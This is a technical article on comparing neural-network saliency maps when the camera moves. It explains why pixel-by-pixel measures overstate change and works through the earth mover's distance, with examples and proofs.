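# Earth mover's distance for comparing saliency maps when the camera moves

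## Saliency maps and what a moving camera does to them

A saliency map is a grid of scores that records how much each location in an image mattered to a model's output. If an image classifier answers "cup", the map should have high scores on the cup and low ones on the tablecloth. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) describes it as a matrix of relevance scores for the input pixels. People mostly view these maps as coloured overlays on the image, but they can also compare two maps numerically. One measure for this, the earth mover's distance, treats each map as a heap of earth spread over the image. The distance is the least work needed to turn the first heap into the second, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

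When the camera moves between the two images, for example because a robot turns its head, the picture shifts and the saliency map shifts with it. A pixel-by-pixel comparison can then show a large change even though the model still relies on the same cup. The earth mover's distance is better in one respect, because it depends on how far the scores have moved and not only on whether they still overlap. But the distance alone can't show whether the camera turned or the model switched to another object. Researchers have used it on saliency maps in several related settings, but apparently nobody has yet validated it on explanation maps from a moving camera.

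### How the maps are made

Most of the maps discussed here are made in one of four ways. A gradient map scores each pixel x by |∂F/∂x|, the size of the change in the model's output F per tiny change in that pixel; *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) credits this method to Simonyan and colleagues in 2014. A perturbation map is made by altering the image and recording how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred a small patch around each location and took half the squared change in a game-playing agent's raw action scores. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), another perturbation method, hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the output high. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues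 (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, uses the feature maps of a convolutional network, which are grids of activations inside the network. It averages the gradient over each feature map Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, then takes the positive part of the weighted sum, max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). An attention map displays the attention weights of a transformer, a network that builds its internal representations as weighted mixtures of pieces of its input. If those pieces are image patches, the weights can be laid out as a grid that matches the patches' positions.

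These four methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and Greydanus and colleagues object that following it tends to lead away from anything that looks like a realistic image. Perturbation by pasting a grey square over part of a picture removes information but also adds an edge that wasn't there. Grad-CAM maps are coarse. The grid was 14 × 14 on the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports 7 × 7 grids from several newer networks on images 224 pixels wide. Each cell in those newer grids is 32 pixels across, so a small camera movement can shift the image by less than one cell.

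Attention weights differ from the other methods because getting them requires neither altering the input nor taking a derivative. They record how the network mixed its inputs, and researchers disagree about how much that reveals about the output. They also don't always form an image. In the Minecraft agent that Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied in *Interpretability in Action*, the attention weights run over the last 128 frames, not over places in a frame. When the weights do form an image, someone has to choose which ones to show. For the robot model in *World-to-Wrist* (2026), each map averages over 32 attention heads (parallel sets of weights) and 16 learned tokens in one layer, and the paper warns against comparing brightness between camera views or time steps. The term "attention map" is therefore best kept for maps built from attention weights, not used for saliency maps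 in general.

### Maps of where people look

The word "saliency" is also used in the study of human vision, where many of the measures for comparing maps come from. A fixation map records where people's eyes rested on an image. For the MIT Saliency Benchmark, which Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analyse in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, an eye tracker recorded the gaze of 39 people as each looked at 300 photographs for two seconds apiece. Viewing an image for that long typically gives four to six fixations per person. The researchers then blurred every fixation point with a Gaussian to produce a smooth distribution. The Gaussian's standard deviation was one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in that set-up. In this field, a "saliency model" is a program that predicts such a distribution from the image. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017)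 treats the prediction as a probability density over possible fixations. Bylinskii and colleagues compared eight measures for scoring the predictions, including the earth mover's distance, which came from image matching and retrieval.

Both kinds of map are grids of numbers, so the same measures can be applied to both without changing the arithmetic. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) used ten of these measures, not including the earth mover's distance, to compare explanation maps for a classifier of lymph-node tissue.

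The standard of correctness for human fixation maps doesn't carry over to saliency maps of neural networks. The peaks of a fixation map show where people looked, within the error of the eye tracker. No comparable record exists of what a network used, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) points out that different saliency methods can give diverging maps for the same model. Still-image benchmarks also don't test camera motion, because the prediction and the fixations belong to the same photograph. Video helps less than one might hope. *Moving Forward with Video Saliency* (2026) reports that in LEDOV, a collection of eye movements recorded on videos, the places people look at cluster in space even across time. A measure can therefore have a long record in research on human gaze without anyone having checked how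 it behaves when the whole scene slides across the frame.

### Where the moving viewpoints come from

Robots are the clearest case of a moving camera. The simulated home robot in Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021), *Habitat 2.0*, relies entirely on onboard sensing, with one camera on its head and another on its arm, so a camera moves whenever the robot drives around the apartment or moves its arm. Wrist cameras, which move with the hand, are common in manipulation because they give a close view of the gripper and the object. Some systems also steer the view as part of the task. *FoveaVLA* (2026) mentions one that predicts pan, tilt and zoom for a physical camera. Its own model instead predicts a box that determines which crop of the image the policy gets next, which shifts the view without moving a camera.

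In *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views*, Duan, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a real two-armed robot with a camera on each wrist and a fixed one overhead or in front, which they call the head view. They made RISE-style maps of how strongly the predicted action changes when masks hide parts of a view. In one example from a basket-stacking task, the two wrist views accounted for 0.59 and 0.26 of the total sensitivity and the fixed view for 0.14, so most of the sensitivity one would want to compare over time was in the views that move. The robot carries out 50 control steps at 20 per second between policy queries, so maps of two different decisions are separated by at least 2.5 seconds of arm movement.

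Cars have the same problem at higher speed. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) mapped which parts of the view from a front-facing camera drove the steering of a network called PilotNet. The maps highlighted lane markings, parked cars and the grass at the road's edge. The researchers then tested the maps by editing the images. Shifting only the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the maps picked out things the steering depended on. It also shows that the steering depends on *where* those things are in the frame, so when the view moves, the output may correctly change even though the model still relies on the same lane markings.

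When a car moves, lane markings and other vehicles slide through the camera image, so the saliency maps change from frame to frame even if the model relies on exactly the same markings throughout. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) found that the salient features changed from frame to frame, and takes this as a sign that the changes between frames are important to the model. They may be, but the car's motion would have changed the maps either way.

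First-person games complete the set. The Minecraft agent that Jucys and colleagues examined receives the game view as its input and turns that view with the mouse, at 20 steps per second. Gradient maps show it relying on the tree while it chops logs, and partway through the job it looks up to reach the logs overhead, which moves the tree down the frame. Older work on game agents mostly escaped this. In Pong and Breakout the view is fixed, and if the saliency moves, then either the ball moved or the agent's reliance did. (So a fixed camera doesn't remove the ambiguity altogether, since objects can move too. It removes the part that affects every pixel at once.)

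### What the comparison is for

Someone comparing two saliency maps may be asking any of three questions, and the same score can be a good result for one question and a bad result for another.

Most often the question is whether the model still relies on the same object. Beylier and colleagues measure this directly by labelling which pixels belong to each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and adding up the saliency within each one. In principle, this sum doesn't depend on where the object is in the frame, as long as the labels move with it. But the pixels have to be labelled, and the method also requires that every object under study be present in the image and that the objects not overlap. A turning camera constantly breaks both conditions. Part of the appeal of the earth mover's distance is that it needs no labels.

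Comparing saliency maps can also test whether the explanation method is stable, meaning that it gives nearly the same map when the input has barely changed. Nishankar and colleagues measured this for 13 methods on up to eight networks, using a score where lower means more stable. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the most stable method by far was attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. It scored 0.090, against 1.939 for Grad-CAM. But the peak of the rollout map landed inside the box around the object only 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point and 93% for Grad-CAM, so a very stable method can be nearly useless for finding the object. When the camera moves, the map should shift in the same way as the input, a property called equivariance, rather than stay where it was.

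The remaining question is whether a map matches some reference, such as human gaze or a hand-drawn outline. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) scored the maps of game-playing agents against the recorded eye movements of human players. The scores measure how human-like the maps are. They are weaker evidence that the agent plays well or that the maps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the output depends on. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) describes a network whose maps were far from human-readable even when it drove perfectly. A reference also has to come from the same view as the map, or the camera's movement will affect the score.

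### A cup, a door and a camera that turns

A small invented example can tell these apart. A camera produces an image 640 pixels wide and has a horizontal field of view of 90 degrees. If it is an ideal pinhole camera, its focal length is 320/tan 45° = 320 pixels. A point at an angle θ to the right of the camera's axis appears at column 320 + 320 tan θ, counting from the left edge.

A cup sits straight ahead, at the image centre (column 320), and a door is 25 degrees to its right, at about column 469. When the camera pans 25 degrees to the right, the door moves to the centre of the image and the cup moves to about column 171. Both stay in view throughout. The example assumes that the cup and the door are stationary and at the same height, that the camera turns without changing its position, and that each saliency map has all its scores concentrated on one spot. "Attention" below means the spot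 on which the saliency falls, not attention weights.

In every case the first map has its saliency on the cup, at the centre. The cases differ in what happens next.

| Case | Camera | Attention | Column of the saliency, first → second image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | still | stays on the cup | 320 → 320 |
| B | pans 25° right | follows the cup | 320 → 171 |
| C | still | moves from the cup to the door | 320 → 469 |
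| D | pans 25° right | stays at the image centre, so passes from cup to door | 320 → 320 |

In B, the map moves although the model still relies on the same cup. In D, the two maps are identical, as in A, although the saliency is now on a different object.

Case D can arise in two ordinary ways. The model may have switched to the door because it is now heading there, or the explanation method may assign higher saliency to the middle of any image. The second possibility is easy to miss on photographs, where the object is usually near the middle. Nishankar and colleagues note that any compact, centre-weighted map will put its peak inside the object's box on nearly every image in their test. Telling the two explanations apart requires a test other than comparing the maps, such as covering the door and checking whether the output changes.

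## Why pixel-by-pixel differences overstate change

The usual way to compare two saliency maps is to pair each location in the first map with the same location in the second, then combine all the differences or products into one number. These measures don't account for how far apart two locations are. In case B of the cup example, the camera pans 25 degrees and the saliency follows the cup. The comparison pairs the column where the cup used to be with a part of the new image that the model doesn't rely on, so the two maps seem to have nothing in common.

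### The measures

Let p and q be two maps on the same grid, each scaled to sum to one, where pᵢ is the mass of p at location i. In the table, "no overlap" means that wherever one map has mass, the other is exactly zero.

| Measure | Definition | Identical maps | Maps with no overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 distance | sum of the absolute differences between pᵢ and qᵢ | 0 | 2 |
| Total variation | half the L1 distance | 0 | 1 |
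| Histogram intersection | Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) | 1 | 0 |
| L2 distance | √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² | 0 | √(Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ²) |
| Cosine similarity | Σpᵢqᵢ / √(Σpᵢ² · Σqᵢ²) | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean | 1 | below 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) | Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) | 0 | infinite, unless a small constant replaces the zeros |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | agreement in mean, variance and pattern | 1 | depends on how much of the image is empty |
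| Rank correlation | agreement in the order of the scores | 1 | below 0 |
| Top-k overlap | share of the k highest-scoring locations that both maps have in common | 1 | 0 |

Total variation is the easiest of these to interpret. It is the share of the mass that has to move to turn one map into the other, whether it moves one pixel or across the whole frame. Histogram intersection is always one minus the total variation, so it gives the same information. This follows because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference. The L2 distance gives more weight to large differences at a few pixels. Brightening a map or stretching its contrast doesn't change the Pearson correlation.

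KL treats one map as the reference (q in the table) and the other as an approximation to it, so the order matters. Le Meur and Baccino (2012), in *Methods for comparing scanpaths and saliency maps*, compared two fixation maps with a Pearson correlation of 0.826 and got a KL of 3.33 or 7.06, depending on which map was the reference. They also consider KL's lack of an upper limit a serious drawback. Some researchers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and bounded, and compares each map with the average of the two. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses a similarity score of this kind to compare model maps with human gaze.

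SSIM comes from work on image quality, where the task is to say how badly compression or noise has damaged a picture. *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) applies it to heatmaps with the formula

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two maps, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. If a map merely shifts and stays inside the frame, its mean and variance don't change, and SSIM over the whole map is then practically the Pearson correlation. But programs usually compute it in small windows and average the results, which makes a large difference on maps that are mostly empty.

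The two common rank correlations are Spearman's, the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and Kendall's, which is based on how many pairs of pixels have the same order in both maps. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses Kendall's with top-k overlap and cosine similarity, a fairly typical set of metrics for testing whether an explanation is stable.

### A blob that moves sideways

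Suppose that all the saliency lies in one round Gaussian blob with standard deviation s, and that the second map is the same blob moved sideways by a distance d. The two profiles are equal along the line halfway between their centres. The first blob has a share Φ(d/2s) of its mass on its own side of that line, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the second blob has a share 1 − Φ(d/2s) of its mass on that same side. The total variation is the difference between these shares, 2Φ(d/2s) − 1. For the cosine similarity, multiplying the two Gaussians and summing over the image gives exp(−d²/4s²). For KL, the logarithm of the ratio between the two profiles changes linearly across the image, and its average over the reference blob is d²/2s².

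| Shift d | Total variation | Histogram intersection | L2 distance ÷ √Σpᵢ² | Cosine similarity | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| 2s | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.12 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 4s | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.02 | 8 |
| 8s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 32 |
| 16s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 128 |

The camera in the cup example has a focal length of 320 pixels. If a blob of width s = 20 pixels lies on a cup at the image centre, a pan of 7 degrees moves it by 40 pixels, or 2s, and the total variation is 0.68. At 14 degrees it is 0.95, although the model relies on the cup as much as before. For a narrower blob with s = 5 pixels, a pan of less than 4 degrees is enough to reach 0.95.

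The bottom two rows show a different fault: every measure in the table except KL gives the same score, to two decimals, for shifts of 8s and 16s. With s = 20 pixels, the first shift is 160 pixels, a little more than the distance from the cup to the door, and the second is 320 pixels, the distance from the centre to the edge of the frame. Bylinskii and colleagues make this point about human fixation maps, where a prediction that doesn't overlap the fixations scores zero however far away it is. The earth mover's distance instead grows in proportion to the shift.

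Top-k overlap has both faults too. The 1,000 highest pixels of any round blob, whatever its width, form a disc with a radius of about 18 pixels, so the overlap reaches zero after a shift of 36 pixels, or a pan of about 6 degrees.

Pixel-by-pixel measures can overstate change even when no camera is involved. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation maps for an image before and after small changes to its pixels, including changes designed by an attacker to disturb the explanation. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small images of handwritten digits and clothes, the maps shared about 40 per cent of their top-k pixels under such an attack. Agreement rose above 90 per cent when a top pixel also counted as a match if it was directly next to a top pixel in the other map, so most of the apparent change was movement by a single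 pixel. The paper also reports that random noise can look as damaging as an attack under the standard measures, which suggests that some studies of "fragile" explanations have been measuring small shifts.

### Scores that depend on the empty part of the map

KL keeps growing with distance, but this growth depends on the extreme tails of the blob, where the scores are tiny. Real maps often have no such tails. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, and saving a map as an ordinary 256-level greyscale image rounds everything below about 1/500 of the peak to zero, which removes everything beyond 3.5s from the centre of a Gaussian blob.

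KL is infinite where p is zero and q is not, so people add a small constant. Bylinskii and colleagues used 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, a default rounding unit in MATLAB. With this constant, KL between two blobs with s = 20 pixels levels off at about 27 (in natural logarithms) as they move apart. With 10⁻⁶, it levels off at about 5. The constant therefore brings back the fault that KL seemed to avoid, and it also determines the maximum score.

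The scores on real fixation maps are hard to interpret for the same reason. Bylinskii and colleagues set a random quarter of the more salient pixels in each fixation map to zero and compared the result with the original. The KL score was 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map, which contains no information about the image. One viewer's fixation map, used to predict where the other viewers looked, scored even worse, at 6.19. Pearson correlation ranked the maps more sensibly, with 0.85 for the damaged map, 0.53 for the single viewer's map and 0 for the uniform map.

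Rank correlation has a similar weakness because it counts every pixel equally, including the thousands that hardly affect the output. This can even help with an ideal Gaussian blob, because the faint tails preserve a rough order of distance from the centre. With s = 20 pixels in a 640 × 480 image, Spearman's correlation is still about 0.9 after a shift of 40 pixels and about 0.5 after the 149-pixel shift of case B. But after the maps are rounded to 256 levels, about 95 per cent of the pixels tie at zero, and the score in case B falls to about −0.05. If the background contains noise instead of zeros, the score depends mostly on whether the noise is the same in both maps.

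SSIM, by contrast, understates the change. In a window where both maps are zero, the formula reduces to (C₁C₂)/(C₁C₂) = 1, which means perfect agreement. The two rounded blobs from the last paragraph each cover about 5 per cent of the image, so the average over windows stays at about 0.9 or higher wherever the second blob goes. Someone who reads 0.9 as "nearly the same map" would miss a complete switch to another object.

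### What the usual remedies lose

The most common fix is to blur both maps. A Gaussian blur of width b turns a blob of width s into one of width √(s² + b²), so the same shift is smaller relative to the blob. With s = 20 and b = 35 pixels (the blur that Bylinskii and colleagues applied to fixations), the total variation after a 40-pixel shift drops from 0.68 to 0.38. After the 149-pixel shift of case B, it is still 0.94. To bring case B down to 0.38, the blurred blob would have to be 149 pixels wide, almost a quarter of the frame. But then case C, where the camera is still and the saliency really moves from the cup to the door, also scores 0.38, because that distance is also 149 pixels. Blurring lowers the score for both camera motion and a change of object, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

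Kamath and colleagues prove that averaging each pixel over a square window never increases the L2 distance between any two maps. Bounds on stability therefore carry over to the smoothed maps, but a lower distance after smoothing is no evidence that the original difference was harmless.

The two maps also need the same blur. Histogram intersection reaches its maximum only when the predicted blob is as wide as the true one, and Bylinskii and colleagues found that it falls off faster than the other measures when the widths differ. For two round blobs centred on the same spot, one twice as wide as the other, the total variation is 0.47, which is more than for a sideways shift by a full width s.

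Matching within a neighbourhood, as Kamath and colleagues do, sets a hard limit on distance instead of a soft one. Their windows are 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels, which suits drifts of one or two pixels. For one photograph of a flower, the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels rose from 0.14 to between 0.40 and 0.62 with the larger window, depending on which map's pixels they widened. To allow for the 40-pixel shift of a 7-degree pan, the window would have to be 81 pixels across, reaching 40 pixels to each side. Any two spots no more than 40 pixels apart in each direction, horizontal and vertical, would then count as the same place.

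A coarser grid does something similar but less predictably. Divide the 640 columns into 7, as a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map does, and each cell is about 91 pixels wide. Mass concentrated at column 320 can move 40 pixels to the left and stay in the middle cell, so the total variation is 0. Mass at column 360 that moves 10 pixels to the right crosses into the next cell, and the total variation is 1. The shorter move gets the maximum score and the longer one gets none, purely because of where the cell boundaries are. (Enlarging the coarse map smoothly to the size of the image hides the jump but doesn't restore the lost position.)

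The shift of the centre of mass avoids these problems. The centre of mass is the average position of the saliency, Σ xᵢpᵢ, where xᵢ is the position of location i. If the whole map slides by d without losing anything at the edges, the centre moves by exactly d, however large d is. The shift takes little compute and is measured in pixels. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) uses the movement of the centre of the highlighted region between frames as one of its measures of consistency, with zero meaning perfect stability.

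Comparing centres of mass reduces each map to a single point. If half of the saliency moves from the cup to an object on its left and the other half to an object equally far on its right, the centre doesn't move, even though none remains on the cup. Background saliency also makes movement look smaller. If 40 per cent of the saliency is spread evenly over the background and stays put while the rest moves 149 pixels, the centre moves only 89 pixels.

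The centre of mass also doesn't show why the saliency moved. Noh and Chan (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, measured both the Pearson correlation and the centre's movement between Grad-CAM maps for successive frames of heart ultrasound. In a network that combines five neighbouring frames, the maps taken just before the combining step had a correlation of 0.18 and a movement of 19.9 pixels; just after it, the figures were 0.31 and 11.1. The later maps are steadier by both measures. But Noh and Chan conclude that such frame-by-frame scores can't distinguish an unstable explanation from a network whose internal features are meant to change over time. A moving camera would add another possible cause of change between maps.

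### Comparisons in which the viewpoint stays the same

Pixel-by-pixel measures are suitable when each pixel shows the same thing in both maps. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) studied networks that steer a simulated car. They used SSIM to compare the saliency map for each clean camera input with the map for the same input after adding random noise. Noise changes the brightness of the pixels but doesn't move the road within the picture, so SSIM is a reasonable choice. A network modelled on chemical synapses, with sparse wiring in four layers, had the most stable maps of the five designs.

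However, the SSIM values are a poor guide to how well the car drives. With the stronger noise, the network with the most stable maps left the road in 11 per cent of its summer runs, against 5 per cent for a larger network with the same kind of wiring but a different synapse model. If SSIM were instead computed between successive frames of one drive, the car's motion would affect the score.

Studies that compare a model's saliency with human gaze can usually compare two maps of the same frame. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, took 100 frames from each of six Atari games and made two maps of each frame, one by perturbing the input of a game-playing agent and one from a network trained to predict where expert players look. The average Pearson correlation between the two maps rose from 0.17 before the agents were trained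 to 0.32 after. Agents that differed only in their random starting point agreed with each other at 0.92, so the gap between the agent and human maps isn't just noise from training.

They also used KL because it is asymmetric, though that property makes it awkward elsewhere. With the human map as the reference, KL is large mainly when the agent has almost no saliency where people look. This is useful because people can pay attention to things they aren't looking at, so an agent that relies on something outside the human gaze isn't necessarily wrong.

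*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) and *GazeAct* (2026) use the same comparison to train robot policies. Both add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between human gaze and the policy's attention map, computed on one grid of image patches for each camera view. Both maps use the same grid, so a moving wrist camera doesn't misalign them. But KL divergence depends only on how much attention falls on the patches that people looked at. If the policy misses those patches, the penalty is the same whether it attended to a neighboring patch or the far corner of the image.

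Ignoring distance may matter little in practice when the prediction and the reference belong to the same still image. When Bylinskii and colleagues ranked the saliency models on their benchmark by each measure, the rankings by the earth mover's distance, Pearson correlation, histogram intersection and two other measures correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.98. They suggest that this is partly because the models' mistakes were often completely off target rather than near misses. When the camera moves, the maps often mark the same object and differ only in its position in the frame.

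The remaining possibility is to align the maps first. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded gaze with camera glasses, so the gaze positions were relative to a camera on the viewer's head. For each photograph on the monitor, they marked two corners of the screen in one video frame and rescaled the gaze points to the photograph. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the resulting map and a map of predicted gaze from GPT-4o. The correlation averaged 0.515 over 33 photographs. The video frame came from the middle of the ten seconds each photograph was shown, so if a viewer's head moved during that time, the error stayed in the map.

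## The minimum transport cost and how it responds to a shift

Unlike the pixel-by-pixel measures, the earth mover's distance (EMD) allows mass at one location to match mass anywhere else, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. If two maps differ only by a shift, the EMD equals the length of the shift.

### From piles of sand to images

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a heap of earth into a given new shape with the least effort. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) traces the problem through Tolstoi in the 1920s to Hitchcock, Kantorovich and Koopmans in the 1940s, who were interested in shipping goods. In 1949 Dantzig solved it numerically by linear programming, which minimises a linear cost under linear constraints.

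Monge's version sends all the mass at one location to a single destination. Peyré and Cuturi point out that this can be impossible when the mass is concentrated at discrete points. If the first map has all its mass in one cell and the second has half in each of two cells, the mass in the first map's cell has to be split. Kantorovich's version allows splitting, and comparing saliency maps requires this because the cell masses in two maps almost never match.

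The idea reached computer vision in 1989, when Peleg, Werman and Rom used it to compare grey-scale images. They treated each pixel's grey level as a number of pebbles and looked for the lowest-cost way to match the pebbles of one image with those of the other, with the cost based on distance in the image plane. Comparing saliency maps is almost exactly the same problem, with saliency in place of grey level. In *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* (2000), Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas used the name "earth mover's distance" (EMD), which Jorge Stolfi had suggested, and moved mass between colours or textures instead of between places in the picture. When they searched 20,000 photographs for red cars and brown horses, the EMD between short lists of dominant colours found more relevant images than the other measures they tried. This is decent evidence for using the EMD in colour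 search, but they didn't test it on saliency maps.

### The optimisation problem

Let the first map have mass pᵢ at location xᵢ, and the second have mass qⱼ at location yⱼ, with each map's masses summing to one. The ground distance dᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from xᵢ to yⱼ. For now it is the ordinary straight-line distance in pixels, ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖. A transport plan is a table of flows fᵢⱼ, where fᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ. The EMD is the smallest value of

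Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

over all plans that satisfy three constraints:

- fᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every i and j, so no plan can move a negative amount;
- Σⱼ fᵢⱼ = pᵢ for every i, so each location of the first map sends out exactly the mass it has (the supply constraint);
- Σᵢ fᵢⱼ = qⱼ for every j, so each location of the second map receives exactly the mass it needs (the demand constraint).

Since the total mass is one, the result is the average distance the mass travels, in pixels. Mathematicians call this the Wasserstein-1 distance, W1. The variant W2 replaces dᵢⱼ with its square, minimises the total, and then takes the square root of the minimum.

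Rubner and colleagues state the constraints slightly differently because they also want to compare distributions of unequal mass. No location can send more than its supply or receive more than its demand, and the total flow must be as large as possible. They then divide the cost by the total flow. When both distributions have a total mass of one, every supply and demand must be met in full, and their definition reduces to the one above.

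At least one plan always exists, since fᵢⱼ = pᵢqⱼ is valid for any two maps. It spreads the mass from each location over the whole second map, so its cost is usually far above the minimum. For two identical maps, it moves mass all over the image, while the best plan leaves everything in place at a cost of zero. Finding the best plan involves 2,401 unknown flows for two 7 × 7 maps and about 94 billion for two maps of 640 × 480 pixels, so the choice of algorithm matters for anything but coarse grids.

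For maps of equal mass, the EMD is a metric if the ground distance is. It is zero only for identical maps, it is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Rubner and colleagues prove the triangle inequality by joining two plans end to end. Moving the mass from A to B and then to C is one way of getting it from A to C, so the minimum transport cost from A to C can't be higher. The frame-to-frame distances in a video therefore add up to at least the distance between the first and last maps, and often to much more, for instance if the saliency moves away and comes back.

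### Eight cells in a row

This invented example uses maps with a single row of eight cells, which are small enough to solve by hand. Map A has half its mass in cell 2 and half in cell 3. Maps B, C and D are copies of A shifted right by 1, 3 and 5 cells. The ground distance between two cells is the difference between their cell numbers.

| Map | Mass in cells 1 to 8 | L1 distance from A | EMD from A |
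| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

The L1 distance can't tell C from D, but the EMD equals the shift each time.

In one dimension there is a shortcut that needs no optimisation. Add up each map from the left, so that the running total at cell k is the mass in cells 1 to k, and then sum the absolute differences between the two running totals. For A and C:

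| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running total of A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total of C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences sum to 3, as they should. The formula works because each difference is the mass that has to cross the border between two neighbouring cells. For example, cells 1 to 3 hold all of A's mass and none of C's, so a full unit has to cross from cell 3 to cell 4. Each crossing adds its mass times one cell to the transport cost. No plan can avoid these crossings, and a plan that keeps the mass in its original left-to-right order makes no others.

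Cohen and Guibas (1997), in *The Earth Mover's Distance*, prove the formula but overstate the result by claiming that only one plan is possible. Only the *net* flow across each border is fixed. To get from A to B, we can move both halves one cell to the right, at a cost of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, or leave the mass in cell 3 where it is and move the mass in cell 2 to cell 4, at a cost of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Both plans are optimal for W1, so if a solver returns the plan with the single long move, that is no evidence that part of the saliency stayed where it was. Under W2, which uses squared distances, the two short moves cost 1 in total and the long move costs 0.5 × 4 = 2, so only the uniform slide is optimal.

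The running total doesn't extend to a full image because pixels in a plane have no single natural order. But Cohen and Guibas show that projecting both maps onto a line never increases the EMD, so the one-dimensional formula gives a lower bound. For example, the EMD between the two maps' column totals equals the full EMD if the map has only shifted sideways. If it has shifted 30 pixels sideways and 40 pixels down, the column totals give 30 and the row totals give 40, while the true EMD is 50.

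### A pure shift costs exactly its length

The pattern in the table holds for a map of any shape shifted in any direction. Suppose the second map is the first one shifted by a vector v, so that the mass pᵢ at xᵢ moves to xᵢ + v.

One transport plan moves all the mass by v, at a cost of Σ pᵢ‖v‖ = ‖v‖. The EMD is the minimum cost over all plans, so it is at most ‖v‖.

To see that no plan is cheaper, take any plan at all. Its cost is an average of the lengths of the individual moves, and the average length of a set of vectors is never less than the length of their average. So

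Σ fᵢⱼ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖ ≥ ‖Σ fᵢⱼ(yⱼ − xᵢ)‖ = ‖Σ qⱼyⱼ − Σ pᵢxᵢ‖.

The equality follows from the supply and demand constraints, which require the flows to sum to the masses of the two maps. The expression on the right is the distance between the two centres of mass, which is ‖v‖ for a pure shift. The EMD is therefore at least ‖v‖, and since it is also at most ‖v‖, it equals ‖v‖.

For W2, the uniform slide has a total squared cost of ‖v‖². This is also the lower bound, because the average of squared lengths is at least the square of the average vector's length (the difference is a variance, which can't be negative). Taking the square root, W2 is again ‖v‖. *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023) includes the same W2 result as a formal proposition.

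The lower bound needs a ground distance that comes from a norm, such as the straight-line distance. Another norm would also work, but it can give v a different length. If mass could only travel along rows and columns, the transport cost for a shift of 30 pixels across and 40 down would be 70 instead of 50.

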